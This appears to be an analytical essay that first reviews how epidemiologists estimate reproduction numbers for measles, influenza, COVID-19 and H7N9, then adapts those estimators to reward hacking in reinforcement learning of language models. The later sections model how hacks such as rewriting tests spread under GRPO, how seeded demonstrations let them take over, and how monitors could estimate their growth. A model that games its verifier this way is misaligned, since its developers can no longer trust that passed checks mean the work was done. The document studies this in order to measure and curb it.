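*Assessment of the status of measles elimination from reported outbreaks* (2004) applied the same three methods to US cases from 1997 to 1999, and each gave an R between 0.6 and 0.7. Gastañaduy, Paul and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the status of measles elimination in the United States*, used four methods on cases from 2001 to 2014 and got 0.72, 0.66, 0.45 and 0.66. None of the confidence intervals included 1, so all the estimates were below the threshold for self-sustaining spread. But the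 highest estimate implies an average chain of 3.6 cases, and the lowest implies 1.8.

*Branching process models for surveillance of infectious diseases controlled by mass vaccination* (Farrington, Kanaan and Gay, 2003) provides much of the mathematics behind the second and third methods. It also uses simulations to test how well the models work when surveillance misses cases, and when an outbreak infects so many people that few can still catch the disease.

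### The twelve-month rule

In the Americas, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) decides whether a country has eliminated measles, on the advice of an independent commission. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) defines endemic transmission as a chain of the same genotype and lineage that continues without interruption for at least twelve months within a country. This rule is based on how long one particular chain has lasted, not on an estimate of R, which describes how well the disease spreads on average.

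A country could lose its measles elimination status even if R stayed below one throughout. Measles goes through roughly 30 generations in a year. At R = 0.9, a single imported case leads to an average of only 0.04 cases in the thirtieth generation, so it would rarely break the rule. But if 500 cases started at once, about 20 people would still be catching measles a year later.

A country can also keep its measles elimination status after an outbreak in which R rises above one. In late 2018, imported cases started a large measles outbreak in close-knit communities in and around New York City where few people were vaccinated. R was almost certainly above one in those communities for a while. Officials declared an emergency, made vaccination mandatory and closed schools, and the outbreak ended by August 2019, as Michaud describes. The United States kept its status because the outbreak had lasted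 less than twelve months. But by the standard of De Serres and colleagues, an outbreak that stops only because officials intervene is a bad sign, however short it is.

ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reported that the United States lost its measles elimination status in November 2026. States had recorded 5,412 cases since the start of 2025. A central question for PAHO's commission was whether the later outbreaks descended from one that began in West Texas in January 2025 or from separate imports. To find out, laboratories compared the genetic sequences of virus samples. Canada had lost its status a year earlier, when PAHO (2025) found that the virus had circulated there for at least twelve months.

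The share of imported cases leads to a similar conclusion without genetic evidence. Michaud gives it as 40% of US cases between 2001 and 2011, 10% in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The formula R = 1−G converts these shares to R values of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.96. The last two values show that local spread had come to account for nearly all cases, but they don't show that R was still below one, because the formula would also give a value just under one if R were 1.3.

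### Detection bias

Officials are more likely to notice large outbreaks than small ones. Cauchemez and colleagues illustrate the effect with a disease whose true R is 0.7 and whose k is 0.5. Officials have a 1% chance of detecting each case, and once they detect one, they find every other case in the cluster. The average cluster has 3.3 cases, but the average detected cluster has 18.3. Single cases make up 65% of all clusters but only 21% of detected ones.

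A cluster of 20 has nearly 20 chances to attract attention, while a single case has one. Anyone who put the average of 18.3 into the formula for chain size without correcting for this would conclude that R was nearly 0.95.

An investigation distorts the imported share as well. It starts from one case and then finds the people around it, many of whom caught the disease locally, so local cases become easier to detect than imports. Cauchemez and colleagues avoid this by using only the first detected case in each cluster. They call the share of these that came from outside F. If detection is rare, the first detected case is close to a random draw from all cases, so F is about the same as G and

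$$R \approx 1-F$$

Better surveillance makes this approximation worse. If doctors detected every case at once, the first case they found in each chain would always be the imported one. F would then be 1 and the estimate of R would be zero, however well the disease was spreading. For this reason, 1−F is always a lower bound on R. But detecting more cases also gives more clusters to count, which makes the estimate less noisy. In one of the paper's scenarios, with an R of 0.5 and 10,000 clusters, the best compromise was to detect 1.5% of cases.

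Epidemiologists applied the method to influenza viruses that people catch from pigs. A new variant of H3N2 had appeared in the United States in 2011, carrying a gene from the 2009 pandemic virus that, according to animal studies, might help it spread. Investigators generally attributed a case to pigs if the patient had been near them within four days of falling ill. Pigs were the source of three of the six first-detected cases of the new variant, compared with 17 of 21 for the other pig viruses.

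| | New H3N2 variant | Other variants |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 6 | 21 |
| First-detected cases infected by pigs | 3 (50%) | 17 (81%) |
| Estimate of R | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to somewhere between 0.8 and above 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

These estimates assume that surveillance detected no more than 1% of cases. That was probably right, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the figure near 0.5%. At a detection rate of 10%, the estimate for the new variant rises to between 0.6 and 0.7, and its interval includes values above one for any value of k.

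The new variant looks more than twice as transmissible as the others, but with only six clusters, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). Ruling out an R above one depended on k and the detection rate, neither of which was known precisely. The detection rate had to be at most 0.7% if k was at the SARS-like value of 0.16, or at most 1.7% if k was 0.5.

Case numbers alone would have been a poor guide to how well the new variant spread between people. Laboratories confirmed 12 human infections in 2011 and 307 in the first nine months of 2012, but most of the 2012 cases were linked to agricultural fairs, where people stand close to pigs. More visitors catching influenza from pigs would raise the count without any change in R.

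Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015) faced a similar bias in *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak in California*. The outbreak started at Disneyland in December 2014, and researchers were studying it because it was large, so any estimate of transmission that included the initial spread in the park would almost certainly have been too high. The team therefore began its analysis with the 40 Californians who caught measles in the park, treating them as seeded cases. Another 91 people in California later caught the same strain.

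The 131 cases caused 91 infections, so R, the average number of infections caused by each case, was 0.69. The interval around this estimate was 0.48 to 1.04, and it was even wider with a smaller dispersion parameter k. An earlier estimate of R, from outbreaks between 2001 and 2011, was 0.52, but the difference could be due to chance.

That calculation assumes that R was constant, which may be wrong. If the 48 cases reported in the next two weeks were the first generation outside the park, R was 48/40, or 1.20, at first. The 91 people infected after the park visit would then have caused only 43 further infections, an R of 0.47. Perhaps parents and doctors became more careful once the news was out. The difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.09), and nobody knows exactly which cases belonged to which generation. Still, measles could have briefly spread fast enough to sustain itself, even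 though R averaged 0.69.

### Estimating R from daily counts

The methods described so far treat R as constant over months or years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted to know whether R was above one in the current week. To estimate this, epidemiologists usually compare each day's local cases with the earlier cases that could have caused them.

People don't infect others at a fixed delay, so the comparison uses the distribution of the serial interval, which is the time between one person's symptoms and the symptoms of someone they infect. Let w_s be the share of serial intervals that last s days. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*, write the expected number of local cases on day t as

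$$E[I_t^{\text{loc}}] = R_t \sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s\left(I_{t-s}^{\text{loc}} + \varepsilon\, I_{t-s}^{\text{imp}}\right)$$

where I^loc and I^imp are the daily numbers of local and imported cases. This is called a renewal equation. Imports appear only on the right-hand side, because they can infect local people but nobody in the country infected them.

A local case causes R_t infections on average, and an imported case causes ε (epsilon) times as many. The factor ε may be close to zero if travelers go straight into quarantine, or more than one if they are business people who spend their days in meetings.

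The choice of ε can decide whether R comes out above or below one. Take a disease in which every serial interval has the same length, so that cases come in neat generations. Suppose the last generation had 80 imported and 20 local cases, and this one has 30 local cases:

| ε | Past cases after weighting | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 80 = 100 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 1.07 |
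| 0 | 20 | 1.50 |

The same daily counts can fit two different outbreaks, depending on how infectious the imported cases are. If they are as infectious as everyone else, the disease spreads poorly and would soon fade without them. If quarantine keeps them from infecting anybody, then 20 people infected 30, and the outbreak is growing by itself.

Creswell and colleagues found the same effect in real data from early 2020. In Ontario, where local cases were rising, they concluded sooner that R was above one when they assumed a lower ε. In New South Wales, where a wave of mostly imported cases was ending, they concluded sooner that R had fallen below one when they assumed a higher ε. In Victoria, assuming a high ε gave estimates of R below one for most of the period, while assuming a low ε gave estimates above one at the start. An official who assumed too high an ε could have relaxed restrictions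 too soon.

They estimated ε from other evidence for two places. In Hong Kong, an earlier study had reconstructed who infected whom. Each imported case had infected 0.74 people on average, compared with 3.68 for each local case, so ε was about 0.2. For 20.8% of the period studied, the average estimate of R was above one with this value but below one with the usual assumption of ε = 1.

In the Chinese province of Hainan, imported cases tended to be older than local ones, and people of their ages meet about 10.5 others a day, compared with 13.4 for people of the local cases' ages. Creswell and colleagues used the ratio, 0.785, as ε, and found that this made little difference to R. In their simulations, the errors were largest when ε was far from one and imports made up a large share of cases.

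Nor are imports always less infectious. In El Salvador, Routledge and colleagues found that imported malaria cases infected more people than local ones did. The imported share depends on ε as well. If an import causes εR infections and each of those starts a chain of average size 1/(1−R), the formula becomes

$$R = \frac{1-G}{1-G+\varepsilon G}$$

With ε = 1, the estimate is again 1−G. For Iran, where G was 21%, an ε of 0.5 would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.88.

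Leaving out imported cases is a common mistake. Roberts and Nishiura (2011), in *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases*, reexamined the arrival of pandemic influenza in New Zealand in 2009. An estimate from the growth of local cases alone had put R at about 2. But some of those people had caught influenza from travelers, and their infections were wrongly attributed to other local cases. When the model included travelers, the estimate fell to 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47). Most of the drop came from including travelers at all, and allowing for the time they had already been ill and for a day's travel changed the estimate only a little more.

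New Zealand's R stayed above one after that correction, but in *EpiRegress*, Jin, Dickens and colleagues (2022) describe places where the treatment of imports changed whether R was above one. They studied COVID-19 from January to September 2021 in New South Wales, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, which all had long periods with few local cases and strict quarantine. For each place, they ran two established programs for estimating R, EpiEstim and EpiFilter, both with imports treated as equally infectious and with imports left out. When imports made up a large share of cases, R was below one with them included and above one without them.

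EpiRegress estimates from the data how infectious imported cases are. The average imported case led to 0.02 local cases in New Zealand, 0.03 in Singapore, 0.04 in New South Wales and 0.10 in Taiwan. Local cases were more than ten times as infectious, so leaving imported cases out was more accurate than treating them as equally infectious. The choice no longer mattered once there were more than 30 local cases a day and imported cases made up less than a fifth of the total.

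These figures are not values of ε, because in EpiRegress an import causes a fixed average number of local cases, whereas in Creswell and colleagues' equation that number rises and falls with R. A fixed number makes sense when travelers infect others through leaks in quarantine, which needn't become more common when shops reopen. It makes less sense where travelers mix freely with everyone else.

Jin and colleagues also tested EpiRegress on simulated epidemics, where its average error in R was between 0.09 and 0.43, compared with 0.41 to 0.95 for EpiEstim. This test was fairly easy because they generated the epidemics with the same equation that EpiRegress uses. The results from the four real places are stronger evidence that ignoring ε is dangerous than that any one method is accurate.

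### When nobody knows which cases are imported

All of these methods require sorting cases into imported and local ones, which is sometimes impossible. In 2013, people in China began catching H7N9 influenza, mostly from poultry at live bird markets, and it was hard to tell whether a given patient had caught it from a bird or from another person.

In *Distinguishing Between Reservoir Exposure and Human-to-Human Transmission for Emerging Pathogens*, Kucharski, Mills and colleagues (2014) used the closure of bird markets to assess whether people were catching the infection from birds or from one another. New cases should stop soon after the closure if birds caused nearly all of them, but continue for longer, at intervals that match the serial interval, if people were infecting one another. Shanghai closed its markets on 6 April, and the last patient there fell ill on 13 April.

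They first tried this on 200 simulated outbreaks with a true R of 0.6. They could recover R without bias if they knew the date of the closure to within a week, even with no other information about how exposure to birds had changed. Without that date, a wide range of R values fitted the data and the estimates appeared biased. The method still worked when only 1% of cases were detected, provided that percentage stayed constant. It underestimated R when a few people caused most of the infections but the model assumed otherwise.

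For the real outbreaks, they estimated R at 0.19 in Shanghai, 0.29 in Jiangsu and 0.03 in Zhejiang, and all three intervals excluded one. Overall, about 13% of cases (interval 1% to 32%) had caught the virus from other people. The estimates also depended on the serial interval. The 0.03 for Zhejiang assumes an average of 9.6 days, and with three days it would be 0.26. Even then, the upper end of the interval for R was 0.69, so the closure still gave good evidence that the virus could not sustain itself among people there.

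## How a rewarded behavior grows under policy-gradient training

Each update changes the whole model, and all the rollouts in one batch together shape the next batch. Nobody can trace a hack back to the particular earlier hack that caused it, so researchers can't count new hacks per hack the way epidemiologists count how many people each measles patient infects.

A growth rate avoids this problem. The growth multiplier, M, is the factor by which a hack's odds change over a fixed number of updates with no injection. If h is the hack rate, the odds are h/(1−h), so a hack rate of 4% gives odds of 4/96, or 0.042. If ten updates raise the rate to 6%, the odds rise to 0.064 and M is 1.53. M is a proposed measure, not an established one, but published equations for reinforcement learning imply values for it.

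### The simplest case

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that depends only on its reward:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z_t}$$

Here π_t(y) is the probability of response y after t updates, r(y) is its expected reward, η is the step size, and Z_t rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Rad and colleagues show that a rule of this form follows from maximizing expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. (That penalty is separate from the KL penalty toward the reference model.)

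To get M, divide the hack's probability by that of the alternatives. Z_t cancels. If the hack earns r_h on average and every alternative earns r_a, each update multiplies the hack's odds by e^{η(r_h − r_a)}, and n updates give

$$M = e^{\,n\eta\,(r_h - r_a)}$$

M is above one exactly when the hack earns more reward than the alternatives. If the verifier always accepts the hack, accepts each alternative 10% of the time, and η is 0.05, then M is 1.05 over one update, 1.57 over ten and 90 over a hundred. If the verifier accepted the hack only 5% of the time, M would be 0.998, 0.98 and 0.78 over the same windows. So a value of M means little without the number of updates. As long as the reward gap keeps its sign, though, a longer window moves M further from one without changing whether it is above or below one.

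The gap usually changes during training, though. An average reward of 0.1 for the alternatives could also mean that a tenth of them are honest solutions that always pass and the rest always fail. M over one update is still 1.05, but over a hundred updates it is only 9.4, because the honest solutions also become more common and soon make up most of the alternatives. M can never exceed 10 in this case. If the verifier accepted the hack only 80% of the time, the gap would start positive and turn negative once honest solutions dominated, so M would be above one over a short window but below one over a long enough window.

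*Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a toy model of how reasoning about reward spreads during training. In this model, the gap can also change because each strategy's success rate improves with practice. A strategy that starts with no advantage can still take over if its success rate rises quickly. The post warns that several of the assumptions are unrealistic, including that practice at one strategy never helps with the other.

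With very small steps, the multiplicative rule becomes an equation from biology called the replicator dynamics:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where p_i is the share of type i in a population, f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread. If we divide both sides by p_i, the growth per existing member is f_i − f̄, which doesn't depend on how rare the type is. One bacterium with a useful mutation divides as fast as each of a million would. In this respect the replicator dynamics resemble an epidemic in its early stages, when R is the same whether ten people are infected or a hundred.

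### Why rare hacks grow slowly under ordinary policy gradients

Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't follow the replicator dynamics. A language model turns scores called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the logit. Real models have logits for tokens, but the theory is easier with one logit z for each type of response to a single prompt. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, the logit of type y changes at the rate

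$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \eta\,\pi_y\,(r_y - V)$$

where V is the pass rate. The multiplicative rule lacks the factor π_y. The factor is there because the hack's logit gets its direct push from rollouts that contain the hack, and a hack with a probability of 1% appears in only 1% of rollouts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same rule for a mixture of policies and notes that it closely resembles the replicator equation without matching it. Natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, would restore the match.

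*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of the extra factor in a simple coin game. A player tries to match an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the time of the switch, the softmax player almost never chooses tails, so its logit for tails climbs slowly even though tails now wins every round. Adding a third option that always loses makes the delay much worse. The player's total shortfall against the best fixed choice then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while under the multiplicative rule it stays constant. A hack that had become rare would presumably return just as slowly if a change to the verifier partway through a run made it accept the hack.

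Rad and colleagues work out the consequences for GRPO. They sort responses into correct and wrong, and write p for the share that are wrong. In the simplest version, with one correct type and one wrong type,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

J is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate, TPR) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate, FPR). σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards, and it appears because GRPO divides by it.

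The factor p(1−p) appears twice. The gradient on the logit is proportional to p(1−p), since the model learns the difference between two types only by producing both. Converting the change in the logit into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1−p) again, because the softmax curve is flat near 0 and 1.

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is √(p(1−p)), so the right-hand side becomes −η p^(3/2)(1−p)^(3/2). The derivation depends only on which responses the verifier accepts. If a hack is the only kind of response that passes, its share h therefore follows the same equation with a plus sign:

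$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \eta\,h^{3/2}(1-h)^{3/2}$$

The hack's relative growth rate, (dh/dt)/h, is about η√h when h is small, so it approaches zero as the hack becomes rare. If other responses also pass, the standard deviation σ no longer shrinks with h, and the relative growth rate falls in proportion to h instead of √h. The same happens in some versions of GRPO that don't divide by σ.

The table shows how long a hack takes to double, in units of 1/η updates, when it is the only response that passes. The times come from solving the equations. Because η means something slightly different in each rule, the useful comparisons are within rows.

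| Update rule | From 0.01% to 0.02% | From 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GRPO | 59 | 6 |
| Policy gradient without the standard deviation | 5,000 | 51 |

GRPO with small groups probably behaves more like the last row when a hack is very rare. The equation uses the true standard deviation of the rewards, which would give a hack an advantage of about 100 at a hack rate of 0.01%, but in a group of eight the advantage can't exceed 2.65. Even at a hack rate of 1%, the equation overstates growth by a factor of nearly four. Growth would also be irregular, since at 0.01% only about one group in 1,250 contains the hack. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, the chance rise and fall of genes in a small population.

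This makes seeding more powerful than it would be under the multiplicative rule. By the GRPO equation, a hack that starts at 0.01% needs about 200/η updates to reach 50%, and 95% of those updates are needed just to reach 4%. Demonstrations that put the hack at 4% before training begins make those updates unnecessary. Without seeding, a run of ordinary length might end before the hack became noticeable, even though reward was making it more frequent throughout.

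### The threshold where TPR equals FPR

In Rad and colleagues' equation, everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. The share falls toward zero when J is positive, meaning the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and rises toward one when J is negative. J = 0 is the case of neutral persistence, and they call the change of direction there a phase transition. If wrong answers are treated as a single class, M is above one exactly when FPR exceeds TPR.

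They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the verifier's verdicts to produce chosen error rates, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
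|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change flipped at the predicted point, but the speeds fit the theory less well. Growth should be roughly proportional to J, so a J of −0.1 should have done damage slowly. Instead, it wiped out nearly all of the model's ability in the time a J of 0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, making the real J lower than intended. They also predict that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy and that noise only delays it. The runs are consistent with this prediction but too short to confirm it, since accuracy still differed between settings when training stopped.

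### One accepted error inside a harmless average

The random flips in that experiment made the verifier accept every wrong answer with the same probability. The theory likewise assumes that all wrong answers have the same expected advantage. Hacks violate this assumption, because a verifier may reject nearly every wrong program and still accept any program that rewrites the tests.

Suppose that on some prompt 10% of rollouts are correct, 2% are a hack that always passes, and 88% are other failures. The verifier accepts every correct answer, so TPR is 1. It accepts 2 of every 90 wrong answers, so FPR is 2.2% and J is 0.978. By the equation for the aggregate, wrong answers should disappear almost as fast as under a perfect verifier. But the hack earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct solution and well above the average of 0.12.

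FPR is an average over the wrong answers the model currently produces, and training changes that mix. The other failures disappear first, so hacks make up a growing share of the wrong answers, FPR climbs toward 1, and J falls toward 0. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct answers, J starts at 0.878 but turns negative once hacks make up more than 90% of the wrong answers. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, so their equation can still give the right direction at each moment, but a team that measured J only once, before training, would get the wrong forecast.

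*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested verifier errors of this kind on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a clean verifier. In one condition, the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 updates. Almost every rollout then passed, so the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with the clean verifier.

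In other conditions, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of sound arithmetic, and accuracy again leveled off early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted fewer wrong answers at the start led to worse results by the end of training, especially for OLMo3-7B. It accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, while the other verifier accepted them on both sides. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model into systematically overestimating or underestimating.

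### When a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward

Most of the time a hack competes with honest solutions that also pass. Under the multiplicative rule, two responses with the same reward keep the same ratio forever. Under policy gradients the commoner one gains, because each logit rises at a rate proportional to the response's own probability. Subtracting one rate from the other gives, for two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂,

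$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \eta\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

*Wrong the Same Way* derives this for a model with separate parameters for each prompt. The more common response's lead grows until V reaches 1, when there is nothing left to learn.

On the prompt with 10% correct rollouts, 2% hacks and 88% other failures, the pass rate is 12%, and the log of the ratio of correct solutions to hacks moves at 0.08 × 0.88, or 0.070, in favor of the correct solution. If demonstrations raise the share of hacks to 15%, leaving 10% correct and 75% other failures, the pass rate is 25%. The log of the ratio then moves at 0.05 × 0.75, or 0.038, in favor of the hack, even though the reward for each kind of response is the same as before.

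We can follow both cases to the end with a change of variables from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. The quantity e^(−z) shrinks at the same speed for all accepted responses, so the difference between any two of them stays fixed while training proceeds. Treating the other failures as one type of response, this gives:

| Pass rate | Unseeded: correct | Unseeded: hack | Seeded: correct | Seeded: hack |
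|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 46% | 4.0% | 18% | 32% |
| 90% | 87% | 2.7% | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.9% | 12% | 87% |

In the unseeded case the hack doubles to 4% and then fades. It gains at first because most of its competitors are failures, and loses later because most of them are correct. M is about 2 over a window that ends at the peak but less than a half over one that ends at a pass rate of 99%, so here the number of updates does affect whether M is above or below one. If the 88% consists of a great many different failures, which is more realistic for programs, the hack barely rises above 2% before it fades. Under the multiplicative rule, the hack would instead end at 17%, still a fifth as common as the correct solution.

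In the seeded case, the correct solution rises and then fades. The hack takes over even if the demonstrations stop before the first update. Under these equations, the reward alone doesn't determine whether a hack sustains itself, because the same hack with the same reward dies out when it starts at 2% but takes over when it starts at 15%.

A hack can gain on every honest method even when honest solutions are more common overall. Suppose 20% of rollouts are honest solutions, split equally among four methods, and 8% use one hack. Each method has a 5% share, so the hack gains on all four. This could matter for coding, where a problem may have many good solutions but rewriting the tests looks much the same every time. The effect depends on what counts as one type of response, which in a real network depends on how much an update on one solution also raises the probability of the others.

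Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the outcome on a single prompt, because it multiplies every logit's rate by the same number. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) makes the related point that GRPO maximizes the probability of an accepted answer, rescaled in a way that never reverses the order. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this objective constrains only the total probability of accepted answers, not how it divides among them. The paper's goal is to preserve a variety of correct solutions, which GRPO tends to reduce to the dominant one. That reduction helps a team worried about hacks if the hack is a minority solution.

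Egashira and colleagues found some evidence that the starting share matters. They repeated their experiment with many three-token phrases as the trigger, with one training run for each. Among phrases that went along with wrong answers, those that were common at the start tended to ruin the model, while rare ones became rarer and did little harm, even though the verifier always accepted them. The phrases also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the formula.

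The formula ignores effects between prompts, which can strengthen or weaken a hack. It also assumes small steps of plain gradient ascent, whereas most training uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. *Wrong the Same Way* notes that under Adam a hack that starts behind the correct answer can overtake it, which the formula rules out. A starting share of 2% therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

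### What the reference model keeps supplying

A KL penalty changes how the competition between responses ends. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as the reference model. With a penalty weight like the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, this policy almost never fails.

This gives the following long-run hack rates for the two starting points:

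| Starting policy | Reference model | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unseeded | No penalty | 0% |
| Unseeded | Unseeded | 17% |
| Seeded | No penalty | 100% |
| Seeded | Seeded | 60% |
| Seeded | Unseeded | 17% |

Penalizing each model for moving away from its own starting point helps the seeded model, where the hack would otherwise take over completely, but hurts the unseeded one by preserving a hack that would have died out. The last row shows why it matters when engineers save the reference model. If they save it before the demonstrations, the optimum is the same as if the seeding had never happened, but if they save it afterwards, the effect of the seeding lasts as long as the verifier accepts the hack.

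*Wrong the Same Way* observed this protection in a tiny transformer that multiplies one-digit numbers. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one prompt, training without a penalty cut the hacks' share of accepted responses by 10.4 percentage points from a starting level near 13%. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the share didn't change. True accuracy also ended at 82.1% instead of 97.8%. (Some of the original decline came from effects between prompts.)

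A real run may stop far short of this optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward one dominant outcome to maximizing expected reward, with the KL penalty only opposing that pressure, so developers have to tune the penalty's weight carefully. At a weight of 0.001, as in DeepSeek's R1 run, the more common response could come to dominate within a few thousand updates, long before the penalty restored the ratio.

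When Rad and colleagues add the penalty to their equation for wrong answers as a class, the sharp threshold becomes gradual. The share of wrong answers settles between zero and one instead of going to either. It settles below the reference model's share if J is positive, at that share if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. As the weight on the penalty shrinks, the level where it settles moves closer to zero or one.

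For GRPO specifically, Mroueh derives in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* how the pass rate changes from one round of training to the next. The analysis assumes that each round finds the exact best policy, given the advantages measured in the round before. Written in odds, the result is

$$\frac{V_n}{1-V_n} = \frac{V_{\text{ref}}}{1-V_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{\,1/(\beta\sigma_{n-1})}$$

where V_n is the pass rate after round n, V_ref is the reference model's pass rate, β is the weight on the penalty, and σ_{n−1} is the standard deviation of the rewards in the previous round, with a small constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero. The pass rate stops changing when it reproduces itself, which makes the equation a fixed-point recursion.

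With V_ref at 12% and a deliberately heavy weight of 1, the pass rate jumps to 75% in the first round, falls to 58% and then 51%, and settles at 50%. It overshoots because the rewards vary less when few rollouts pass, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the advantages larger. At a weight of 0.1, the pass rate reaches nearly 100% in a single round.

Mroueh compared the recursion with a real training run on grade-school math problems, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and a weight of 0.1. Average success rose from 21% to only 37.5%, well below 100%, partly because a limited number of gradient steps doesn't find the exact optimum in each round. The recursion matched the results on individual questions better. Success rose quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those the model had never solved before training.

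The recursion also preserves the reference model's mix of accepted responses, so the hack rate rises and falls with the pass rate. If the unseeded model is the reference in the example with a weight of 1, the hack rate rises from 2% to 12% in the first round, then settles at about 8%.

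## Adapting the estimators to a training run

A team that knew how often its verifier accepts each kind of response could work out M from the equations for policy-gradient training. In practice it has a log of the demonstrations it injected and a count of the on-policy rollouts that a monitor flagged as hacks. A health ministry works from much the same kind of record, so its estimators are a reasonable place to start. Using them on a training run is an adaptation, not an established method, and the pieces carry over like this:

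| Epidemic | Training run |
|---|---|
| Case | An on-policy rollout that the monitor flags as a hack |
| Imported case | A demonstration of the hack that the team injects |
| Generation | A fixed number of updates |
| R | M, the growth multiplier over that number of updates |
| ε, the infectiousness of an imported case relative to a local one | The pull of one demonstration on the model, relative to the pull of one on-policy hack |

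With these substitutions, the renewal equation becomes

$$h_{t+1} = M\,(h_t + \varepsilon\, d_t)$$

where h_t is the number of on-policy hacks in generation t and d_t is the number of demonstrations. It is an approximation for rare hacks, whose number is nearly proportional to their odds.

### A plateau of 40 hacks

Take the run with the steady hack rate of 4%. Each update uses 1,000 on-policy rollouts, of which about 40 are hacks, plus ten demonstrations of the same hack. Let one update be a generation. (Few real runs change this fast, so realistic values of M per update would be closer to one.) If the count holds at 40, then 40 = M(40 + 10ε), and

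$$M = \frac{40}{40 + 10\,\varepsilon}$$

The table shows three values of ε that fit this plateau equally well, and the number of hacks each one predicts if the team stops or doubles the injection.

| ε | M | Ten updates after stopping | One update after doubling | Long after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 22 | 42 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 48 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

Epidemiologists would first try estimating M from the share of imported cases. Ten of the 50 hacks in each batch were demonstrations, so the estimate is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. This is right only if ε is 1. If ε is 0.25, meaning a demonstration has a quarter of the effect of an on-policy hack, M is 0.94, and more than half the hacking remains ten updates after the demonstrations stop.

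The hack rate can plateau even when M is above one. ε, counted per hacking demonstration, is negative if the demonstrations are part of a mostly honest SFT set that lowers the hack rate. At ε = −1, the same plateau gives an M of 1.33, and the hack rate climbs when the team removes the set.

The plateau can't settle the matter because it depends on M and ε only through one combination. Setting h_{t+1} equal to h_t gives

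$$\frac{h}{d} = \frac{M\varepsilon}{1-M}$$

which is 4 in every row of the table. Comparing two plateaus doesn't help, since doubling the injection eventually doubles the hacks whatever M is. The rows differ in how fast the count moves from one plateau to the next. Creswell and colleagues had to take ε from other evidence because nobody can schedule the arrival of travelers, but a team can schedule its demonstrations.

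A training team could, for example, randomly inject either zero or 20 demonstrations in each update, then regress the number of hacks in the next update on the current numbers of hacks and demonstrations. The first coefficient estimates M and the second estimates Mε, so dividing the second by the first gives an estimate of ε. Statisticians fit epidemics in a similar way. *On the Almost Sure Central Limit Theorem for Vector Martingales* (2008) writes a branching process with immigration as a regression on the current count and a constant, which estimates the average number of offspring and the average number of immigrants together. In a training run, the injected demonstrations are the immigrants, and the team can improve on the constant by using their actual number in each update.

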